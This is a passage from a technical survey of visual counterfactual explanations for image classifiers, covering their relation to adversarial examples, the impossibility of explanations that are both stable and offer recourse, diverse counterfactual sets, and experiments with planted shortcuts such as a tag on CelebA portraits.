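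| ACE | Gradients passed back through the filter | Diffusion model | In the filter, and in repainting inside the mask |
| Region constraints (RCSB) | Gradients | Schrödinger bridge | When the model fills the chosen region |
| Flow matching (LeapFactual) | Labels | Generative model, flow network | When a leap adds features typical of the class, especially past the boundary |
| Feature editing (Mirror-CFE) | Features, final-layer weights, gradients for training the generator | Generator, discriminator | When the generator turns features into pixels |
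| Concept layer (C-VCE) | Gradients, for the mask | Diffusion model trained with concept labels | When switching one concept changes others that go with it |
| Object edits (V-CECE) | Labels | Stable Diffusion, vision-language model, object locator and outliner | In the choice of objects, and in repainting |
| No classifier (He and Gori) | Nothing | GAN trained on two groups of images | Everywhere, because the picture describes only the data |

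## Theory: counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A generative model can add features that the classifier does not use. On an ordinary classifier, searching for a counterfactual without a generative model usually returns an adversarial example. Researchers disagree about whether that image is a failed explanation or an accurate one.

### One optimisation problem

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. Both solve

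min over x′ of d(x, x′)  subject to  f(x′) = y′ ≠ f(x)

The first paper on adversarial examples used Euclidean distance for d, while Wachter and colleagues used a weighted sum of absolute differences, but the problem is otherwise the same. They called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

Wachter and colleagues thought adversarial examples explained little, partly because the distance functions used in that research favour tiny changes to many inputs. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify a picture. The altered pixel is easy to see, yet it explains no more than faint noise does. Wachter and colleagues also objected that adversarial images do not come from a "possible world". But such images can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a poor camera, so they can occur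 in the real world.

Browne and Swift argue that the inputs differ in meaning. An applicant understands "income" but can do nothing with the redness of one pixel, although the algorithm treats both as numbers in a list. They suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of hidden units, the intermediate values that a network computes. In their invented example, a picture was labelled "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had the value 0.32. If the value had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". This approach requires hidden units with clear meanings, and the evidence that such units exist was mixed in 2020. Researchers had found one unit that responded to sports balls, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

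### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how invisible noise can change a decision. Suppose it computes the score f(x) = w·x + b for a portrait x and labels the portrait "smiling" if the score is positive. The portrait has 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, and every weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01. Its score is −5, which the sigmoid function converts to a 99.3% probability that the person is not smiling.

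The smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that brings the score to zero is

δ = (5 / ‖w‖²) · w

Here ‖w‖² = 150,528 × 0.01² ≈ 15.05, so each input changes by 5 × 0.01 / 15.05 ≈ 0.0033. This is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file, which is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039. Slightly larger changes in the same direction alter the decision. Saving the picture in whole grey levels does not prevent this, because each change rounds up to a full level, and together the rounded changes raise the score by about 5.9.

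The large number of inputs makes this possible. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has only 784 inputs, so with the same weights and margin, each would have to change by 0.64, more than half the range from black to white. The changes must also match the signs of the weights, even though they look like random noise to a viewer. If their signs were random, changes of 0.0033 would typically move the score by only 0.013, because most of them would cancel out.

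Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences would not reliably prevent this, because the sum is 500 whether all the inputs change by 0.0033 or 1,000 of them change by 0.5.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this example explains their behaviour. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) summarises several competing accounts. On one account, networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in this way. On another, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, which lie just outside the real data, near a tilted boundary. On a third, adversarial examples work through patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that people do not use. If the third account is right, a classifier that responds to the noise is using real information,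 and an explanation that hides the noise hides part of how the classifier works.

### When an explanation and an attack coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the solutions that particular algorithms return. They assumed that the score is linear near the input. With squared Euclidean distance, weighted by λ, and a target score s, the method of Wachter and colleagues then changes the input by

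δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to its boundary. In the linear case it needs a single step:

δ = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

If the target score is 0, both methods move the input in the same direction, and their results differ by a distance of

|f(x)| · λ / (‖w‖ · (λ + ‖w‖²))

This gap shrinks to zero as λ does. (The paper gives a non-zero λ for an exact match, but its derivation drops a factor of 1/λ.) The original search also shrinks the gap when it raises the weight of the prediction loss, since distance then counts for less. The gap is also smaller for inputs near the boundary. In the example above, λ = 1 would leave the two results 0.08 apart and each about 1.2 or 1.3 from the original portrait. A third method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, moves the input by c · w, where c is the weight of its loss, and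 matches the others at c = −f(x)/‖w‖².

The parallel between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples remains when the methods use a generative model. The counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the "natural adversarial example" attack both look for the nearest latent code that changes the decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical objectives if they share an encoder and a generator and every feature may change. Their outputs are then at most L · (r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances that the two searches moved in latent space and L limits how much the generator can stretch distances. This bound is weak evidence of similarity, because it would hold even if the searches had moved in opposite directions.

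The experiments compared how strongly each method changed each feature in income, bail and credit records. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two gradient-based attacks was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical ranking of features. It was 0.98 to 1.00 between C-CHVAE and the natural attack, but only 0.63 to 0.70 between C-CHVAE and the gradient-based attacks. How similarly two methods changed the features therefore depended more on whether they used a generative model than on whether they were designed to explain the classifier or to attack it.

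None of these experiments used images, and the theory covers neural networks only where a linear approximation is accurate. An explanation can still be useful despite the equivalence. If an attack on a lending model returns "earn £5,000 more", the applicant can understand it as easily as any counterfactual.

### Being wrong and being nearest

Freiesleben accepts that one search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but denies that they are the same thing. A digit classifier that correctly labels every image that has a true label would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a particular 3. It would have no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified.

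A counterfactual to x is an input c that minimises d(c, x) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x). An adversarial example is an input a with d(a, x) < ε, where f(a) differs from both f(x) and the true label of a. Unlike a counterfactual, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but it need not be the closest input to x that changes the prediction.

A counterfactual should stay close to the original input because unnecessary changes can mislead people. Suppose two altered versions of a rejected loan application would both be approved, but the one further from the original also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. If the model does not use gender, an applicant who sees only that version may wrongly conclude that her gender affected the decision.

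Freiesleben also doubts Browne and Swift's claim that meaningful inputs distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An applicant might trick a lending model by reporting two more pets than they own, even though the number of pets is a meaningful input.

The definitions separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, but they do not determine which images are faithful, because the true label describes the picture rather than the classifier. In the earlier watermark example, the label "smiling" is wrong, so the portrait is an adversarial example if the change is small, yet it is also a faithful explanation.

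Misclassification helps explain why searches for image counterfactuals go wrong so often. Images of different classes usually lie far apart, so the nearest input that the classifier labels differently is likely to be one that training did little to prepare it for.

### What should a faithful image show?

On one view, a counterfactual should reflect the classifier's behavior even if the resulting image looks odd. Altmeyer and colleagues want counterfactuals that are "only as plausible as the model permits". Their method, ECCCo, uses no separate generative model. It adds a penalty for uncertain predictions and an energy term to the usual prediction loss and distance. The energy is the negative of the target-class score before softmax, so low energy means that the classifier treats the image as typical of the class. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise object that methods with a separate generator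 produce images that do not follow the classifier's decision boundaries. Taken strictly, this view implies that if invisible noise changes the decision, the noise is the explanation, and a generative model that replaces it with a raised mouth misrepresents the classifier.

On the other view, a counterfactual should reflect the classifier's main, large-scale behaviour. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender and colleagues require a plausible change that the classifier responds to strongly, so that the search does not stop at a local irregularity. Their method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient until the original's decision changes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* similarly describes adversarial images as exploiting a model's vulnerabilities instead of its semantic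 understanding, so that they fail to show which features would need to change.

The linear classifier is a problem for this second view. Its gradient is w at every point, so smoothing does not change the gradient, and the search returns the same noise. Because w is the whole model apart from one constant, these invisible changes are not accidents caused by local irregularities, and there is no "semantic understanding" behind them.

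However, the noise is not the only accurate answer. Suppose that realistic portraits differ from one another only along certain directions, and let Pw be the part of w that lies along them. The smallest realistic change that reaches the boundary is

δ = (5 / ‖Pw‖²) · Pw

If ‖Pw‖² is 1% of ‖w‖², this change has a length of 12.9, ten times that of the noise, and is much more likely to be visible. Like the noise, it comes from the classifier's weights. It shows which differences between real portraits affect the score, while the noise shows the smallest change of any kind that has the same effect on the score. In this idealised case, the restriction only removes directions. A real generative model can also add its own features, and then the objection from the first view applies.

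The strict version of the first view also fails, because it would make every valid counterfactual faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues use a weaker version, which measures faithfulness by the counterfactual's average distance from images typical of what the classifier has learned. They generate these images by starting from random pixels and repeatedly lowering the energy while adding a little randomness. A 9 with faint noise can score badly even though the classifier labels it 7, because it is still almost the original 9 and can be far from the typical sevens.

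Freiesleben warns that a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, may not be accurate enough for explanation, even if it is good enough for an attack. This concern applies to SCE, which uses a smoother copy of the classifier. SCE checks that the original classifier changes its decision, but this does not show that the original relies on the same features as the copy.

Whether adversarial noise or a realistic change is the better explanation depends on the question. A security tester needs to know about the noise. A radiologist who wants to know which signs in real scans affect the decision needs the realistic change, provided someone has tested it on the original classifier. Telling the radiologist that this is the smallest change that alters the decision would be misleading.

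### Three conditions for faithfulness

Bender and colleagues later turned the second view into three conditions, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. For an original x, a counterfactual x′ and a data manifold M, they require:

1. **On the manifold.** The counterfactual is a realistic image: x′ ∈ M.
2. **Stable neighbourhood.** All realistic images within a small radius of x′ also receive the target class.
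3. **Alignment.** The change points along the normal w of the local decision boundary, the direction at right angles to it: |cos(x − x′, w)| ≈ 1.

The first and third conditions can conflict. In the portrait example, every realistic change lies along the allowed directions, so its cosine with w is at most ‖Pw‖/‖w‖ = 0.1. The third condition is therefore reasonable only if it uses Pw, the component of the normal along the manifold, instead of w.

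The second condition is necessary because realism alone does not exclude adversarial examples, though researchers long suspected that it might. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning (2021)* lists several papers that argue, with experiments on synthetic data and small image collections, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. If so, the classifier works well on realistic images and badly elsewhere, and a good generative model would be enough to exclude adversarial examples.

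*Adversarial Spheres (2018)* tested the idea on artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. The points lie on spheres, and a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre. The attack takes up to 1,000 small steps that increase the classifier's loss. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on the manifold and keeps its true class. The attack still found points that the classifier got wrong.

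High-dimensional geometry makes such errors hard to avoid. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, almost all points lie close to any given equator. The edge of a cap that covers a millionth of the surface is about 0.21 from that equator, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If a classifier is wrong only on this cap, it is right 99.9999% of the time, but nearly every point is still fairly close to an error.

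Experiments on images suggest the same conclusion, although realistic images do not form a sphere. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization (2018)* confirms that standard adversarial examples leave the manifold, but also finds others that stay on it. It treats these as generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on realistic images outside the training set. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples (2022)*, attacks restricted to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than unrestricted ones, though some of the resulting images may have lain slightly outside the real manifold.

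A counterfactual search confined to realistic images can therefore still end at an isolated mistake, so the second condition also covers the neighbours of x′.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the three conditions directly in high dimensions. For the first condition, no formula defines which pixel arrays are realistic, and a generative model only approximates the manifold from examples. Their editing method, DiDAE, changes one component of an image's internal representation at a time and keeps that component within the range seen in validation images. They note that the result may still be unrealistic, because nothing else constrains the edited representation as a whole.

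The second condition covers far too many neighbours to test. If realistic images near x′ vary in 50 independent ways, trying two settings of each gives about 10¹⁵ images. Random samples can easily miss a failure. Suppose a counterfactual in the linear example has a score of 0.5. Random noise of 0.0033 per input would almost never change its label, but a change a tenth as large would do so if its direction were chosen using the weights.

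The third condition depends on the normal to the decision boundary. A deep network's boundary curves, so the normal changes from point to point, and finding the dominant normal requires choosing how large a region to average over. Measuring it along the manifold again requires knowing the manifold. Bender and colleagues therefore use substitute scores, such as the share of class flips that also occur in a separately trained copy of the classifier. They acknowledge that noise that fools both models would pass this test.

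### Counterfactual images made without the classifier

A successful flip can be weak evidence of faithfulness, as He and Gori's images show, because they were made without any classifier. Their method swaps only the features specific to each group, in this case brain scans with and without a tumour. To isolate these features, one auxiliary network is trained to predict the group from the shared part of a scan's code, and others are trained to predict the specific part from the shared part. The method learns to make both predictions fail, which pushes information about the tumour out of the shared part.

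A classifier enters only afterwards, to score the results. The shares of images that obtained the target class were:

| Method | Information from the classifier | Adding a tumour | Removing a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | None | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | Gradients | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Gradients | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| TIME | Predicted labels | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| SDXL-LoRA, a text-to-image model adapted to the scans | None | 73.1% | 82.4% |

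The method that did not use the classifier did about as well as the best method that used its gradients. When removing tumours, even the adapted text-to-image model beat DiME. A high flip rate therefore cannot show that a method reveals anything about the classifier, because a convincing image of the other class will usually change the decision of a reasonably accurate classifier.

Suppose that all the tumour scans, and none of the others, came from a hospital whose scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner. The swap would probably copy the mark along with the tumour. A classifier that detects tumours and one that detects only the mark would then both change their decisions, so the same picture would serve as the explanation for both. He and Gori note that their method cannot establish causes without strong further assumptions.

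Under the definitions of Altmeyer and colleagues, a method that generates images without using the classifier can be designed only for plausibility. Its images are also faithful if the classifier has learned the true distribution, but people usually ask for an explanation to find out whether it has.

Such images can still be useful as test inputs. If someone adds a tumour without the scanner mark and the decision changes, the tumour was enough to change it. This evidence comes from the classifier's response to a controlled change, not from the realism of the image. A method for explaining classifiers should meet a stricter requirement and return different images for two classifiers that rely on different features.

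## Theory: why explanations that offer recourse can be unstable

An explanation method can use the right classifier and still give opposite explanations to two people whose data are almost the same. A poor search algorithm causes some of these differences, but others would occur even with a perfect one. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no method can both point everyone towards a change that works and keep its explanations stable.

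### Recourse sensitivity and continuity

The theorem concerns attribution methods, which give each input feature a weight. For a model f and an input x with d features, the explanation φ(x) is the list of d weights. For an image, the weights form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest weights. Counterfactuals fit the same format, because the difference between the counterfactual x′ and the original x, φ(x) = x′ − x, also has one number per feature.

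Fokkema and colleagues treat φ(x) as a direction in which the person could move. The person can change their input by a distance of at most δ, and there may be other limits, such as an age that nobody can change. A utility function u(x, y) measures what the person gains by moving from x to y, and a gain of at least τ satisfies them. The useful destinations are then

T(x) = { y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ, the person may move to y, and u(x, y) ≥ τ }

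A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α · (y − x)  for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

If the person can reach a useful destination, the explanation φ(x) points towards one, though not necessarily the nearest. The length of φ(x) does not matter. If the person cannot reach any useful destination, φ(x) can be anything.

The paper calls a method "robust" if φ is continuous, meaning that φ(x₂) approaches φ(x₁) as x₂ approaches x₁. This is a weak form of stability, since the explanation can still change very quickly as long as it doesn't jump. Lipschitz continuity is stricter and requires a fixed number L such that ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all pairs of inputs. A method that is not continuous is therefore not Lipschitz continuous either.

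### The theorem and the idea of its proof

The assumptions are mild:

- The distance δ is greater than zero.
- The utility depends only on the two scores f(x) and f(y).
- There are two scores z₁ and z₂ such that moving from z₁ to z₂ satisfies the person, but staying at z₁ does not.
- The inputs include a straight line segment longer than δ, along which the person may move.

The person may be able to change all features, at most k of them, or only certain combinations. In each case, there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Ordinary classification meets the assumptions if a negative score means rejection and a positive score means acceptance.

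A model with one feature and the score f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least τ, where 0 < τ ≤ δ². Moving left by δ changes the score by

(x − δ)² − x² = δ² − 2δx

This is at least τ when x ≤ (δ² − τ)/(2δ). By symmetry, moving right works when x ≥ −(δ² − τ)/(2δ). With δ = 2 and τ = 1, moving left works for everyone with x ≤ 0.75, and moving right works for everyone with x ≥ −0.75.

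These two regions overlap, but neither contains the other. At x = 1, the explanation φ must point right, because moving left reaches −1 at best, where the score is the same. At x = −1, it must point left. So φ is negative at −1 and positive at 1, and if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. Every point in that range has at least one direction that works, but φ gives no direction where it is zero, so a continuous explanation cannot offer recourse at all of them.

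SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, fails in this way. Its explanation for x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, although moving by 2 in either direction would raise the score by 4.

The full proof replaces the parabola with a flat-bottomed valley so that it works for other utilities. The score is z₁ up to a distance of 0.75δ from the centre and z₂ beyond 0.875δ. From 0.5δ, a person can reach z₂ only by moving right, and from −0.5δ only by moving left. The result also holds with more features. With two features, φ could turn from left to right through "up" without ever being zero, but if the score depends only on the horizontal position, moving up does not change it.

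### Opposite advice near the centre of a circle

The paper's example for counterfactuals has two features and the score f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1. The model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and accepts everyone else. For a rejected person who is not exactly at the centre, the nearest counterfactual is x/‖x‖, the closest point on the circle, so

φ(x) = x/‖x‖ − x

A person at (0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the right, and a person at (−0.01, 0) should move 0.99 to the left. The two people are 0.02 apart, but their explanations differ by 1.98, a ratio of 99. At (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0), the ratio is 999, and it grows without limit as the two points approach the centre. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes φ continuous.

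Choosing a destination other than the nearest one does not always help. Fokkema and colleagues show that if people can move by at least 1 but less than 2, no method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous for this circle. If they can move by more than 2, everyone inside can leave in any direction, so a method could point them all to the left. That advice is stable, but someone at (0.9, 0) would have to move 1.9 to the left when moving 0.1 to the right would have been enough.

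### A rejected profile photo

The same geometry appears in a small image task. Van Erven had tried to get a new transport card for the Dutch railways and could not work out what was wrong with his picture. For the paper, the team made 53 greyscale profile pictures from a single icon of a person, with varying contrast between person and background, and labelled them by hand. The classifier's score is

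f(x) = (mean brightness of the person − mean brightness of the background)²

It accepts a picture if the score is at least 5,961.34, which corresponds to a difference of about 77 grey levels. This threshold sorted the pictures perfectly.

The team then applied several saliency methods, including SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, to rejected pictures. For one picture, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME gave usable maps, which amounted to lightening the person and darkening the background. For another, every method gave all pixels the same weight. That weight was zero for the gradient-based methods, tiny and negative for SHAP, and large and positive for a version of LIME with hand-drawn regions. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps offered recourse, although darkening the background would have worked.

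The zeros occur because the score is the square of the contrast, so its gradient vanishes when the person and the background have the same mean brightness. Such a picture lies at the bottom of a parabola, like x = 0 in the example above.

A nearest counterfactual would avoid the flat map, but it could change abruptly after a tiny change in the picture. If the person is one grey level lighter than the background, the nearest accepted picture has a lighter person and a darker background. If the person is one level darker, the reverse is true. Two pictures that look the same would therefore receive opposite advice, and both pieces of advice would work. The experiment shows that the problem can arise with images, but because it uses a known formula and only one icon, it cannot show how common the problem is.

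### What the theorem does not say

The theorem states that problematic models exist, but some models, such as linear classifiers, are not problematic. Fokkema and colleagues expect problems in most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks, because partly overlapping regions like those of x² are enough to cause them. This is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

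They give an exact criterion only for people who can change just one feature at a time. If nobody is satisfied without a change, stable recourse exists exactly when everyone who has an option can be given a direction that works, so that groups with different directions never touch.

A minimal-distance counterfactual is always recourse sensitive, so the theorem also does not imply that counterfactuals fail to provide recourse. If the nearest useful destination is within δ, φ(x) points towards it, and if it is further away, T(x) is empty and any explanation meets the requirement. However, such counterfactuals can be discontinuous. Recourse sensitivity is guaranteed only when the counterfactual is the true nearest point among those the person may move to. The image methods described earlier are not guaranteed to find that point, so they may lack both recourse sensitivity and continuity.

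The theorem applies to a fixed model, so it does not cover retraining. *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation*, a 2026 dissertation that restates the result, adds that people who follow counterfactual explanations change the distribution of the data over time. This can lower the model's accuracy and even invalidate the explanations.

An unstable explanation can still be faithful. In the circle example, the shortest way out reverses at the centre, and an explanation that hid this would misdescribe the model. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) asks whether explanations should stay the same after slight changes at all. For example, researchers studying how climate change affects sea turtles may want explanations that react to small differences in temperature. The case for stability is strongest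 when explanations go to affected people, since two similar applicants expect similar answers. Even then, if a method could not offer both, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before stability, which seems right because stable advice that does not work is of no use to an applicant.

Recourse sensitivity has little practical meaning for medical scans, but jumps in the nearest counterfactual depend only on the shape of the decision boundary, so they can occur with scans too.

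### When both properties hold

Both properties hold if the accepted inputs form a convex set, which means that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Suppose f is continuous, people are free to change everything, and U = { y : f(y) ≥ 0 } is convex. Then every input x has exactly one nearest point P(x) in U, and φ(x) = P(x) − x is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Two explanations never differ by more than the two inputs do, by a standard property of such projections, so the ratio that reached 99 in the circle example cannot exceed 1 here.

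The circle example violates the condition because the model accepts (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but rejects the point halfway between them. If the model accepted people inside the circle instead, the explanations for people outside would be stable. Only a model with a flat boundary, such as a linear classifier, can meet the condition in both directions.

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be unusable to any viewer. The linear portrait classifier from the previous section has perfectly stable explanations, but its nearest counterfactuals add only invisible noise.

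Image classifiers are unlikely to meet the condition in pixel space. To meet it, a classifier would have to label the average of any two smiling portraits "smiling", even though that average looks like a double exposure.

### Why rare ties affect many people

If the score is continuous and there are no limits on what people can change, nearest counterfactuals jump only at inputs that have more than one nearest counterfactual. These ties have measure zero, so a person drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being at one. In the circle example, the only tie is at the centre.

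A tie also affects the people around it. Everyone within 0.1 of the centre has a counterpart on the opposite side, at most 0.2 away, whose explanation differs by at least 1.8. If people are spread evenly over the circle, 1% of them are this close to the centre. Ties can also form a surface instead of a single point. In the photo example, they include every picture in which the person and the background are equally bright. Fokkema and colleagues point out that in extreme cases every possible input could be close to a jump, but measurements are needed to find out how many real images are.

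### Explaining with abstract features

One way to avoid this instability is to explain the decision with features in which the model is linear. The circle model makes the same decisions as x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is linear in x₁² and x₂². The explanation can then be "move further from the centre", which is correct for everyone inside the circle and does not change abruptly. For the profile photo, it would be "increase the contrast".

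Such an explanation lets the person choose the direction, which is reasonable if they understand the feature. It is harder to apply to pictures. Mirror-CFE, for instance, works with the encoder's features, in which the boundary between two classes is flat. But those features often have no clear meaning, and a generator that turns them into a picture has to increase the contrast in one particular way, so the jump can return in the pixels.

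### Giving a set of explanations

When several directions are about equally good, a method that returns only one must drop the rest. Fokkema and colleagues therefore suggest returning many or all of the directions that work, and judging stability by how much the whole set changes.

Leofante and Potyka (2023) develop this idea for counterfactuals in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*. Let D(x) be the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual. Their "exhaustive explainer" returns every counterfactual c that is at most ε further away:

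d(x, c) ≤ D(x) + ε

With ε = 0.05 in the circle example, the sets for (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) both contain the entire circle, because its nearest point is 0.99 away and its furthest is 1.01 away. The two people therefore receive almost the same explanation.

In general, a nearest counterfactual c of x₁ also appears in the set for any x₂ of the same class that is less than ε/2 away. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which gives D(x₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + D(x₂), and therefore

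d(x₂, c) ≤ d(x₂, x₁) + D(x₁) ≤ 2 · d(x₁, x₂) + D(x₂) < D(x₂) + ε

Counterfactuals at the edge of the tolerance have no such protection. Suppose a model with one feature accepts everyone at −1 or below and everyone at 1 or above, and let ε = 0.1. The set includes both −1 and 1 at x = 0.05, but only 1 at x = 0.051. The tolerance moves the jump away from the tie at x = 0 but doesn't remove it. This jump is less harmful because the person loses the more distant option and keeps the nearest one.

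The inequality for D also shows that the distance to the nearest counterfactual is stable even where its direction is not. Both people near the centre of the circle are 0.99 from acceptance. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that if a counterfactual is truly the nearest, every input closer than it gets the original decision. A counterfactual that may not be the nearest doesn't guarantee this. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, for continuous models, a counterfactual without any stability guarantee narrows down the possible models no further than the original prediction does. A continuous function can match the reported scores and still take any values at a finite number of other inputs. A set of examples should therefore come with the distance and a statement of what the method guarantees.

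The complete set is infinite when features are continuous, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it. Their algorithm takes the training examples that the classifier assigns to the other class and keeps those nearest to x. It drops any that lie in almost the same direction from x as one already chosen, then moves each remaining example straight towards x as far as it can without changing the example's class. In the experiments, it returns at most five counterfactuals.

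They compared this algorithm with DiCE, an established method for generating diverse counterfactuals, on small neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. They generated one set of counterfactuals for an input and a second set after adding random noise to it, then measured how far each counterfactual was from the closest one in the other set. On data about the popularity of online news, the average distance was 0.21 for their algorithm and 0.61 for DiCE. On diabetes data, it was 0.09 for their algorithm and 0.18 for DiCE. Results varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.21 on the news data.

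This algorithm would need changes for images, because the points on a straight line between two photographs are overlaid blends of both. Searching in a latent space could avoid these blends, but the choice of alternatives would then depend partly on the generative model. Running a randomised method such as DiME several times would not replace the algorithm, because the resulting images might miss some of the main alternatives.

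Some methods return a continuous region instead of separate examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one that uses robust optimisation to find a region of counterfactuals that remain valid under small perturbations. This helps a person who cannot follow the advice exactly. It does not by itself solve the problem of ties, because the region may lie entirely on one side of the input while the region for a nearby input lies on the other.

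A method could also return nothing when the answer is ambiguous. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies seven combinations of desirable properties that are each impossible for a counterfactual method to satisfy in full, and all seven include the requirement that the method always return an explanation. But returning nothing near a tie would withhold advice from people who have more than one good option. For the profile photo, showing two pictures would be enough, one with a darker background and one with a lighter one.

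## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary classifier uses, so there is no right answer to check a counterfactual against. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training images, confirm that the trained classifier relies on it, and then see whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

### Three planted shortcuts

Bender and colleagues tested SCE, the method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, on three datasets with planted shortcuts. SCE searches for counterfactuals using a smoother copy of the classifier.

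The first, Square, consists of artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The images vary only in the brightness of the square and background and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends on whether the square's brightness exceeds 0.5, but in the training images the background's brightness usually indicates the same label. The network learns to use the background instead because it covers more pixels and never moves. Square is a hard test for methods that favour small changes, because revealing this shortcut requires changing most of the image.

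The second dataset adds a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits, and the tag's opacity correlates with smiling. The tag is an easy feature to learn because it looks much the same in every portrait, while smiles vary. The researchers also know exactly which pixels it covers.

The third uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The task is to detect cancer cells in the centre of a small patch. The images really do differ between hospitals, because scanners and staining vary. Bender and colleagues planted only the correlation with cancer, by choosing a subset in which all malignant patches came from one hospital and all benign patches from another. To see what a counterfactual changed, they trained an oracle, a second classifier used only to judge the images. They trained it to predict both cancer and hospital on the full collection,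 which lacks this correlation.

Testing a classifier on images without the correlation shows whether it relies on the shortcut. If the background agrees with the label in 98% of the training images, a network that uses only the background is right on 98% of similar images, but on only 50% of a test set in which all four combinations of background and label are equally common. For Square, researchers can also generate every possible image and plot the classifier's decision against the two brightness values. Bender and colleagues did this in their 2026 paper on DiDAE, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, and found that the classifier relied almost entirely on the background. They also trained a blond-hair classifier on portraits in which hair colour nearly always matched gender. An approximate version of the same plot suggested that this classifier relied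 about equally on both.

### How SCE searches

SCE first trains the smoother copy, f̂, to reproduce the outputs of the original classifier f. Researchers call this distillation. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, give the objective as

min over f̂ of E[ KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x)) + λ₁ · L_MixUp + λ₂ · L_LS + λ₃ · L_Adv ]

The first term measures how much the copy's class probabilities differ from the original's, and the other three make the copy smoother. MixUp trains it on blends of two images, with labels blended to match. Label smoothing (LS) discourages extreme confidence, and adversarial training (Adv) keeps the gradient steady. The copy has the same architecture as the original, but its activation functions are never completely flat, so the gradient is less likely to vanish.

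The search then starts from the original image, z = x, and repeats four steps:

1. Add noise ε to the current image, denoise it with a diffusion model, and pass the copy's gradient back through the denoising: z ← z − γ · ∇f̂(denoise(z + ε)). Here f̂ is the score for the original class, so the step lowers that score.
2. Undo any change that an earlier counterfactual for the same image already made. This is the lock.
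3. Restore the original pixels wherever the image has changed little, and blend the edges by repainting.
4. Give the result to the original classifier, and stop if it assigns the target class.

ACE repaints only once, after the search, which can make a valid counterfactual invalid. SCE repaints at every step, so it searches only among images with few changes.

The lock makes the explanations diverse. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second must keep it and might remove the hat. Zeid and Bender's version adds up how much the earlier counterfactuals changed each area and confines the next one to areas they barely changed. It also replaces the purpose-trained diffusion model with a general pretrained generator, which allows images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. SCE usually finds only one or two distinct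 counterfactuals per image. It then groups the changes from the whole dataset by direction and puts the group with the largest average change first.

Locking pixels works only when the features occupy separate parts of the image. Blond hair and apparent gender overlap in a portrait, so locking the pixels of one also restricts changes to the other.

### How the experiments score the images

The flip rate shows only how often a method obtains the target class. Bender and colleagues add a *non-adversarial rate* to find flips that exploit quirks of one particular network. They distil another copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and compute

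non-adversarial rate = flips that also change the new copy's decision / all flips

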